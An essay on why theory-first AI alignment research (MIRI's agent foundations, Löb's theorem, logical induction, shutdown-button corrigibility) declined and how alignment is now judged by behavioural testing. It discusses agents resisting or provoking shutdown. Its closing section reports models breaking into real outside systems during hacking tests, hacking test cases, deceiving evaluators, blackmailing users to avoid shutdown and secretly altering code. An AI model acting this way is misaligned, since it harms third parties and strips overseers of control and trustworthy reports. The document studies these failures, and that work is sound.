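# How the decline of theory-first organizations changed what counts as solving AI alignment

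## Theory-first alignment research and the claim about its decline

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. This can be difficult even with a small machine, such as one described in a Quanta Magazine column that met its objectives by always driving backward. Somebody can notice that problem and rewrite the objective, but alignment researchers worry about systems so capable that nobody would get the chance. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this worry to a wide public in 2014 with his bestseller *Superintelligence*.

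Researchers disagree about what it would take to solve AI alignment. A success criterion is a stated condition that a method or system must meet before alignment counts as solved, or solved well enough to proceed. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits of what those agents can do, and have not lost control of them. He also lists stricter standards that he does not adopt, such as "permanent safety", which would require humanity to be permanently secure against loss of control. Two engineers could agree on every fact about a well-behaved system and still disagree about whether alignment was solved, because one accepts Carlsmith's definition and the other requires permanent safety.

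In the 2000s and 2010s, a few organizations wanted a theory explaining why a very capable AI would stay safe, and they thought nobody should call alignment solved without one. Few alignment researchers insist on that today. People who lived through the change still argue about whether the demand was mistaken or its defenders just lost the means to keep making it.

### Theorems and experiments

Theory-first research seeks definitions, theorems or explanations of safe agency before testing methods on existing models, or instead of testing them. Testing an off switch, for example, may not show whether it will always work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent may create subagents, such as copies of its own source code running on other machines. The switch could then stop the original while the copies keep running. A thousand successful tests would not reveal this problem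 if the agent had no occasion to copy itself during them. A theorist therefore wants to define mathematically what it means for an agent to cooperate with the people correcting it, a property called corrigibility, and then prove that a given design and anything it might build have this property.

Some proofs about switching off idealized agents exist. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) sets out a provable safety layer with an input terminal through which people can force the agent to switch itself off. The agent remains fully certain of its objectives, and the paper compares the agent's stance to "bureaucratic blindness" rather than humility. The same paper calls a more ambitious agenda "highly speculative" because that agenda first needs breakthroughs on old conceptual puzzles about self-reference. Theorists already disagreed, then, about whether to settle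 for a theorem about a specified mechanism or seek a new account of what an agent is.

Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect existing models and judge methods by measured results. For example, OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by collecting people's judgements of a language model's answers and training the model to produce answers that people prefer. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI in those years, recounts the result in *What just happened?* (2026) and grants that it was impressive engineering. He adds that a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work.

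The raters' preference doesn't show what a far more capable system would do about an off switch. A theorem about an idealized agent applies to GPT-3 only if somebody shows that GPT-3 resembles the idealization. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature survey, gives the standard reason for wanting theory anyway, which is that a failed attempt to provoke bad behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if a future system could behave well to pass its evaluations and act dangerously afterwards. The survey argues that people would ideally build systems they have stronger theoretical reasons to trust. It found two papers in the category it labels "safety by design".

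### MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the organization most closely tied to the demand for theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a theoretical programme on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. One part, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), sought a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. Its topics included logical non-omniscience, the situation of a reasoner that has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public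 communication ahead of research.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) covered much more than alignment theory. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 and hired philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, who wrote about human extinction, the ethics of human enhancement, biological risks, brain emulation and the search for extraterrestrial life. FHI's own list of key papers has about sixty entries. Eight are listed under AI safety, and two of those are surveys of expert opinion about the future of AI. The institute mattered to alignment theory because it employed a few theorists and gave the Oxford name to the whole subject. Its closure in April 2024 affected alignment theorists, but it also affected people working on a dozen other subjects, so it was a smaller blow to demanding alignment criteria than the closure of an institute devoted to alignment theory would have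 been.

Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and is the field's largest philanthropic funder. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Because it is so much larger than the other funders, its staff's view of which research is promising greatly affects who can afford to do research at all.

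### The claim that theorists lost their standing

Institutional standing is the money, posts, prestige, and influence over training and hiring that let a group keep its questions on a field's agenda. The causal claim is that strict criteria for solving alignment dropped out of discussion because their defenders lost this standing, not because anyone had shown the criteria to be wrong. The claim implies that if MIRI and like-minded groups had kept pace with the rest of the field in money and recruits, most alignment researchers would still want an explanation of why a superhuman system stays safe before they called it aligned.

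The claim is strongest when it doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind. In an invented example, a field has twenty researchers, ten of whom insist that solving alignment requires a theory. Over a decade, 180 people join who have never encountered that requirement. The share who insist on it falls from half to one in twenty, although all ten remain and still hold that view. This is a composition effect, a change in a field's average view that comes entirely from who joins and who leaves.

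Newcomers learn what the alignment problem is from whoever teaches them, and who gets to teach depends on standing in the field. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a much-discussed essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, complains that BlueDot, whose introductory course is usually recommended to beginners, has dropped its agent foundations module. Without that module, students may never consider the theory-first criteria for solving alignment, even to reject them.

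Wentworth's 2024 essay describes how grants can have a similar effect. In its example, two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks a hard one, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier one and has results to show, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are working on whatever yields visible output. Ngo adds that researchers hesitate to question the prevailing approach because they want to stay inside existing networks of money and power.

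Ngo now favours agent foundations and Wentworth prefers the kind of theory physicists do, so both are explaining why their own side lost. One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay read most of it as a complaint that other researchers have different taste. Wentworth also admits that selection for easy problems would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The Alice and Bob story therefore supports only half of the causal claim, the half about how a view can disappear without a debate. Whether critics refuted the criteria can only be settled by looking at what they said.

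### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is that theory-first research declined because its arguments failed, and some critics think those arguments were poor from the start. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay describes agent foundations as "a castle in the clouds". The commenter argues that its early case relied on rough analogies, especially to evolution, and on simplifying assumptions, such as an agent with infinite computing power or with a strict boundary between its decision-making and the outside world. By the mid-2010s, the commenter says, neural networks were succeeding and did not fit this picture, and the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. A defender replied in the same discussion that mathematicians and machine learning researchers routinely take models to infinity, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to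 remove the boundary assumption.

Other critics say that deep learning made the theory irrelevant, whatever its quality. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude tricks and intuition, so the alignment of deep learning systems will probably come that way too. Aschenbrenner was writing about Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team who had turned to mathematical work, so the doubt extended well beyond MIRI. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike judges alignment by measurement. Leike reviews the misbehaviour of particular models, such as one that hacks its test cases and another that often deceives in evaluations, and concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". If experimenters can find such faults and train them away, waiting for a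 theory looks like a poor use of time.

The irrelevance argument has considerable historical support. Christiano predicted "prosaic" AI, advanced AI built by scaling known methods without new insight into the nature of intelligence, and Ngo concedes that events have borne this out. But the prediction doesn't settle what people must know to make such AI safe, and Ngo hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks even though their builders never needed it. Theory has lost the argument in the sense that matters here only if someone has given good reason to stop asking for an explanation. Showing that MIRI misjudged the route to advanced AI, or even that HRAD was the wrong method, is not enough.

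What counts as solving alignment is hard to pin down even inside AI companies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a memo for colleagues at Anthropic. It describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, so its author evidently thinks solving alignment takes more than good behaviour in today's models.

On a mixed view, failed arguments cost the organizations their standing, and the lost standing then did further damage. A third commenter on Wentworth's essay, whom MIRI had once supported, says that MIRI pioneered agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter faults MIRI for poor organization and for neglecting earlier research, but considers the broad goals of agent foundations indispensable to any serious attempt at alignment. If the commenter is right, MIRI's failure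 discredited those goals without being evidence against them. A funder's fair judgement that certain papers were weak could likewise have led to fewer salaries for anyone who shared the papers' aims.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree about matters that a historian could check.

| Explanation | Order of events | Who changed their mind | When funding returns |
|---|---|---|---|
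| Lost standing | Theorists lose money, posts and students first. The criterion then drops out of papers and courses. Refutations are missing, or come afterwards. | Hardly anyone. Veterans keep their view and newcomers never held it. | Theorists bring back the old criterion at full strength, without needing a new result to justify it. |
| Lost argument | Criticism, failed research or the success of deep learning comes first. Researchers drop the criterion and funders follow. | Former defenders, including some with secure posts, and they give their reasons. | New theory groups set weaker criteria, or set the old ones and persuade nobody. |
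| Mixed | A visible research failure comes first, then the loss of money and prestige. Criteria that the failure never touched disappear last. | Funders and onlookers, who judge the criterion by the organization. Many defenders give up the method and keep the criterion. | New groups keep the criterion, try other methods and distance themselves from the old organizations. |

None of these tests is clear-cut. MIRI's leaders are an awkward case for the middle column because they did change their minds about something. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reports that the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would yield significant results in the time available. But someone can believe that a theory is necessary and that nobody will find it soon enough without abandoning the criterion. A critic might answer that many years of work with too few results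 is itself an argument against the programme, perhaps the best one available.

In the invented example above, the theorists lost no money, but everyone else gained some. A historian who looked only for budget cuts would find none and might wrongly conclude that standing played no part, so the figures to compare are shares of the field's money, posts and students. Dates can also mislead. Funders read researchers' work and talk to them before they publish, so a grant decision can come earlier than the published criticism that explains it.

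The return of funding seems to be the closest thing to an experiment, but it can also mislead. Researchers adapt their aims to the available grants, so if a criterion returns with the money, that may show only that funding gets a criterion taken seriously. Its return would be better evidence about the original decline if theorists had produced no important new results in the meantime. If the criterion doesn't return, the reason may be that a generation of researchers has trained on other problems and doesn't want to switch. The strongest evidence would come from a theory group with secure funding and the freedom to choose its own standards. If such a group chose a weaker criterion than MIRI's, lack of standing would probably not be the whole reason.

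## What theory-first researchers required of a solution

In his early work, Yudkowsky called his goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI far more capable than people that still benefits them. He expected such a system to improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently smart machine could design a smarter one, which could then do the same. The system's goals would have to be good at the start and stay the same while it rewrote its own code, including any code it used to decide which rewrites to accept.

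This is a severe requirement because small risks compound. Suppose a system rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite independently has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving its goals intact. The chance that the goals survive all thousand rewrites is about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). To raise that chance to 99.9 percent, the risk per rewrite has to fall to about one in a million. Mathematical proof is one of the few ways to check software to anything like that standard, which helps explain why Yudkowsky's colleagues spent so much time on imaginary agents that prove theorems.

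A capable agent would probably want to keep its goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual argument: an agent that maximizes some quantity U can expect more U if its future self also maximizes U. But the agent may be unable to tell whether a particular rewrite of itself would preserve its goals, and MIRI thought that solving this problem needed a theory.

### The 2014 agenda

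Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, turned this ambition into a list of research problems. They see three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and getting the agent to help its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Work on the first challenge, called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), covers how an agent should model a world that contains it, choose actions, reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out, and assess agents smarter than itself.

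Soares and Fallenstein don't think even extensive testing is enough. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and error, had to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick on a simulated board that had only the features its designers considered relevant. They worry that a smarter-than-human system would find far stranger tricks, some of them only after it had left the test environment.

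Solving every problem on the agenda would not have produced an aligned AI. The agenda includes only problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely hand to an AI. It leaves out program verification, which it describes as crucial, because other computer scientists were already working on it.

### Diamonds and deconfusion

MIRI's researchers looked for problems by asking which parts of alignment people would still be unable to solve "even if the problem were much easier", according to a short explainer, *What technical problems is MIRI working on?*. MIRI later called this kind of work deconfusion. The explainer's example replaces human values with the goal of having as many diamonds as possible. The problem becomes easier still if the programmers have a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Even then, nobody knows how to write the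 program, so the difficulty can't lie only in the complexity of human values or the cost of hardware.

Earlier work partly answers the question of how such a program should learn. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from, and gives simpler programs more weight. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, and called the ideal agent AIXI. Both designs need unlimited computing power, which the easier problem allows, but they also place the agent outside its world, observing it through a channel. A real machine runs on hardware inside the world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Solomonoff's method doesn't specify which worlds those are or which of them count as simple.

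AIXI would also be a poor diamond maker. It maximizes a reward signal, and a very capable version could do this best by seizing control of the channel that delivers the reward. The programmers could instead define a diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms and program the machine to maximize those. But if the machine later models the world using quantum physics, the programmers need to have specified how it should identify atoms in its new model. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. The agenda reports sharper formulations of these questions but no solutions. Five years later, in *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) were still offering what they call an informal survey of the obstacles facing an agent inside its own environment.

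Soares and Fallenstein defend this way of working with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position, unlike a sum, doesn't determine the next step. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but the ideal player defines what a good move is and so explains why a practical shortcut might find one. MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. One weakness of the analogy is that chess has exact rules and a known way to win, while it was an open question whether intelligence could be described as compactly.

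### Choosing well against a copy of oneself

The agenda also includes finding a procedure that identifies an agent's best available action. In an invented game, two copies of one program sit in separate rooms, and each can take $1 for itself or send $2 to the other. If a copy treats the other's choice as fixed, taking the dollar always leaves it $1 better off. But identical programs make identical choices, so the only possible results are $1 each or $2 each, and the copies do better by sending the money. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that gets such cases right, even when the second program is written in a different language or matches the first only 98 percent of the time.

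They thought this necessary because an AI could become very powerful with a defective decision procedure, and might then act badly in systematic ways even if its goals were good. They reported two promising starts. One was updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai that outperforms the standard causal theory. The other was a family of programs that read each other's source code and cooperate without letting anyone exploit them. A deterministic program does only one thing, and the central remaining difficulty was that no existing theory gave a satisfactory account of what would have happened if it had done something else.

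### The Löbian obstacle

Friendly AI's stability requirement appears in the agenda as Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. If a parent agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. So a parent has to approve a smarter successor on general grounds, without knowing exactly what it will do.

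MIRI studied this in formal logic. Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent reasons in T and is considering a successor that acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish that □(this action is safe) holds for any action the successor takes. To conclude that the action is safe, the parent also needs the general rule "if □φ, then φ".

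Löb's theorem rules this out. In the form that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives, if T proves "□φ → φ", then T already proves φ. The proof is short:

1. By a standard method for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ".
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so from step 1 it proves that if □L, then □(□L → φ), and therefore that if □L and □□L, then □φ.
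3. T also proves that if □L, then □□L, because one can check a proof mechanically. So T proves "□L → □φ".
4. Now suppose T proves "□φ → φ". Together with step 3, this gives "□L → φ", which is L itself.
5. T has now proved L, so it also proves □L. From □L and "□L → φ" it proves φ.

If T had the rule for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 1 = 2. A consistent T therefore has the rule only for sentences it can already prove. The parent can accept "if the successor proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that T can prove safe without the rule. This doesn't help when the parent can't foresee the successor's actions.

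The parent can get around this by using a stronger theory. Let T+1 be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true. A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in T+1, because Löb's theorem applies to T+1 as well. So each generation has to use a weaker theory than its parent, and a line that starts at T+10 reaches T after ten generations. Starting at an infinite level only delays the problem, because every descending sequence of levels is finite.

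Weaker theories also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. Peano arithmetic can prove, for any particular height of monster, that the player always wins eventually. It can't prove this for all heights at once, though the next theory up can. An agent that moved to weaker theories as it improved its hardware would run faster but be able to prove less.

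In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found some technical ways around the descent. One is an endless series of theories, each of which accepts the proofs of the next as long as a particular number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, this condition always holds, so trust never runs down. The series is an ingenious proof that the descent isn't inevitable, but nobody would want to build an agent that way, because an agent using the first theory would have to believe that ZF is inconsistent.

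Whether the obstacle matters for real machines is less clear. No practical AI runs its life by proving theorems, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the problem may look like an artefact of formal logic. They reply that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. Limited computing power is no escape for an agent that does rely on proofs, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. (The theorem has its uses too. Take two programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. They can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation, and by Löb's theorem that is enough to prove they will cooperate.)

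### Probability in place of proof

At a MIRI workshop in November 2012, Christiano suggested instead that an agent that can't completely trust its own proofs might still assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In a draft paper in March 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can come very close to describing its own probabilities. If the probability the agent assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences.

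In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky explains how this avoids paradox. The sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30 percent" is true if the agent gives it 29 percent and false if the agent gives it 30 percent. Christiano's agent answers that its probability is almost exactly 30 percent, perhaps slightly above or below. It can estimate the value to within any margin, however small, but cannot know it exactly.

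Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proof shows such an assignment of probabilities exists without showing how to compute it, and that no one had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it to approve a successor. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs also don't guarantee good decisions. Suppose option A pays 10 unless a certain self-referential sentence is true, and the agent gives that sentence a probability of 10 percent. Option A is then worth about 9, while option B always pays 5. The rules still permit the agent to be certain that it will choose B and to believe that the sentence would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then takes the 5 and never tests its belief about A.

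Logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, gave a much fuller account. It addresses the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty, which arises because ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Under that theory, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't computed the digit should give that about a 10 percent chance. Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive way to assign such probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process could even approximate it.

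*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The paper's criterion is that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion and derives many good properties from it. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n. Its probabilities also become logically consistent in the limit.

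One of those properties is close to what the theorem-proving parent could not have because of Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later consider φ more than 95 percent likely, then it now considers φ at least about 95 percent likely. Using high probability instead of proof avoids the paradoxes. This result has an exception for self-referential sentences, where the reasoner can see that its future self will be slightly wrong.

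Logical induction was an incomplete solution, and the paper introducing it describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The self-trust result also concerns a reasoner's own future beliefs, while a parent agent has to judge the actions of a successor that may have a different design.

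Some of what researchers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no probability function definable in arithmetic can assign a probability to every sentence of a language extending arithmetic and also agree with every truth about the ordinary whole numbers. Logical inductors avoid this limit by leaving some questions undecided. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic eventually assigns high probability to the claim that a search of any length it can compute will find no contradiction in the axioms, but it never treats their consistency as certain.

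Twelve years after the workshop, researchers working on successor agents were still proving basic theorems about idealized agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong of FHI with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but adds that he gave no positive result about when such agents preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, their probability-weighted average payoff.

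### An agent that accepts correction

Soares and Fallenstein expected programmers to make mistakes when specifying an AI's goals. They considered having the AI learn values from examples. If the training data labelled happy people as good, the simplest lesson might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the AI might fill the world with smiling animatronics. So they asked for methods by which a system would detect what its examples leave open and ask its operators about it. The agenda describes only first attempts at this, so the goals in an early system will contain mistakes, and an agent with stable goals will preserve them.

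MIRI required a solution to be corrigible. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves its programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself and builds new systems. In one of MIRI's closest statements to a success criterion, Soares and colleagues considered failure to achieve corrigibility "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

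Theory-first researchers wanted an agent with no motive to resist, and they rejected penalties for deception. An agent with a motive to deceive would search for ways to mislead people that the penalty's wording didn't cover, and they thought a program that runs such a search is already dangerous, even if the search fails. They compared adding a penalty to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

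To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written down its normal goals, which may contain errors, and a second set of goals that reward shutting down. The agent's overall goals should combine the two so that:

1. the agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
2. it has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button;
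3. it has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to;
4. it builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise, it pursues its normal goals.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent will give up some reward to keep people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 50, it will try to get itself shut down, and might do harm on purpose to get the button pressed. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had proposed a remedy, which was to make the AI indifferent to being shut down. In its example, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on humanity, and the AI has a motive to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to being blown up. Soares and colleagues achieve indifference with a compensation term. When someone presses the button,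 the agent receives its shutdown reward, minus what it expected that reward to be, plus the reward it expected if nobody had pressed.

This meets the first condition and removes the simple motives to fight over the button, but it fails the fourth condition. In a hypothetical example, an agent is writing software for construction machinery. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly longer to write, so it is worth 99 under the normal goals instead of 100. Machinery that keeps running after a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −1,000 under the shutdown goals.

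| | Machinery obeys shutdown | Machinery ignores shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Someone presses, before compensation | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Someone presses, after compensation | 99 | 100 |

The compensation exactly cancels the disaster, so the agent prefers the dangerous machinery by one point whether or not anyone presses the button. It would still prefer that machinery even if the disaster were a million times worse.

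A coin toss shows how the second and third conditions can fail. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 when nobody presses it. After tails, the arm presses the button, and the compensation raises the agent's payoff to 10 as well. The agent expects 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so it builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would have a motive to remove it, which would break the second.

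Soares and colleagues thought a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder to them because the fourth condition conflicts with the fifth. An agent that pursues its normal goals exactly as if nobody will press the button won't devote any resources to preparing for the press. Somebody has to decide how much it should devote, and setting no limit is a bad answer because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but his agents act as if they held false beliefs and accept bad bets.

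These failures don't depend on the logic behind the Löbian obstacle. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explainer, points out that they follow directly from maximizing expected utility, without any esoteric ideas about agents. Someone could still deny that future AI systems will maximize expected utility, and Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution might have to abandon that framework. Even then, their condition about successors would remain, and so would a version of Yudkowsky's original demand. Arbital's entry *Utility indifference* requires that an AI want to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself. On this view, the agent's willingness to accept correction has to stay stable, while its other goals can change.

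### Proof, explanation and justified confidence

MIRI's publications contain at least three demands of different strength, although people often describe it as having demanded a mathematical proof of safety. The strongest demand is formal proof, which in the chess example would show that a given program never loses. A weaker demand is an explanatory theory like Shannon's, which defines good play and shows why the program's shortcuts should come close to it. The weakest is justified confidence, which requires only that people have some good reason, before the next match begins, to expect the program to win it.

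MIRI came closest to demanding proof when it discussed self-modification. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that high-confidence reasoning in critical situations "may require something akin to formal verification", and compared this with the standards for autopilot software. But they expected most of an AI's reasoning to be probabilistic and treated logic as a good place to start. They never asked for a proof that a whole AI system would benefit humanity, and it is hard to see what such a proof would look like when nobody can state human values formally.

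Soares and Fallenstein's agenda mainly called for explanation. They wanted to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and precisely why that system should be expected to solve it. They said the second question had to wait until practical smarter-than-human designs existed. They accepted that people might build powerful AI from methods nobody understood, but claimed that probably nobody could align such a system. Two years later, when MIRI (2016) invited questions from the public, it described its purpose similarly, as gaining a deeper and more formal understanding of such systems so that other researchers would be better placed to design safe ones.

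MIRI wasn't consistent about how necessary all this was. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) presents the agenda's topics as problems that "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned systems. The agenda itself mostly says that progress on them would make alignment easier, and allows that early smarter-than-human systems might do some of the remaining work if people could trust them enough. A theory of logical uncertainty, for example, is a requirement for alignment in the first text but could be seen as a very useful tool in the second.

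The demand for justified confidence is the hardest of the three to reject. Soares and colleagues end their paper on corrigibility by asking for some understanding of what it takes to be confident that a system will cooperate with its programmers, before anyone builds a generally intelligent one. The deadline matters because programmers may not get a second attempt if the system can resist correction. Few people who take the danger seriously would object to this demand. MIRI then argued for a stronger one, that programmers must be able to explain why the system behaves well. Its reasoning was that a smarter-than-human system will face situations that no test included and find options that no programmer imagined, so only such an explanation can justify confidence about what it will do there. An experimenter can accept the deadline but reject the need for an explanation, on the grounds that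 engineers have often had good reason to trust machines they couldn't fully explain.

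## What counts as success in alignment today

AI developers in 2026 judge alignment mostly by how their models behave. Ngo reported in August that one of the most senior alignment researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told him that the best way to track the company's progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it is. MIRI wanted to know in advance why a much more capable system would stay safe, which people can't learn from using today's Claude.

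The remark is second-hand, and Ngo repeats it to criticize the attitude behind it. It may have been practical advice to an outsider rather than a description of how Anthropic makes decisions. Ordinary use would miss most rare failures. If a model did something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000, a person who had 1,000 conversations with it would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Developers and outside evaluators therefore test on a much larger scale. Anthropic also publishes long arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

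### Counting bad behaviour

The simplest test is to give a model a chance to misbehave and count how often it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

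Anthropic also searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking evaluation. That search found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. In August, staff found a fourth case among transcripts it had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan had found signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

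Nine in 43 is about one in five, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The figures come from different models, tasks and definitions of misbehaviour, so neither is evidence that the other is wrong, but they show how much a rate depends on which runs the testers include. Neither figure estimates how often Claude would misbehave if a company put it in charge of a research laboratory.

It can also be unclear what an incident reveals about a model. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An attack on a real company is much more worrying if the model has worked out the truth and carries on than if it still believes its instructions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic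 sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that the configuration error best explained such incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. More counting wouldn't settle that dispute, because both sides can agree on the number of incidents and still disagree about what they show.

Some evaluators try to grade incidents as well as count them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each incident on two scales: how deceptive the agent was, and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. To apply the second scale, a grader has to judge what the agent believed when it acted, which restores part of the old demand for explanation.

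Researchers also invent situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In their newer simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence later results.

### Arguing that the risk is low

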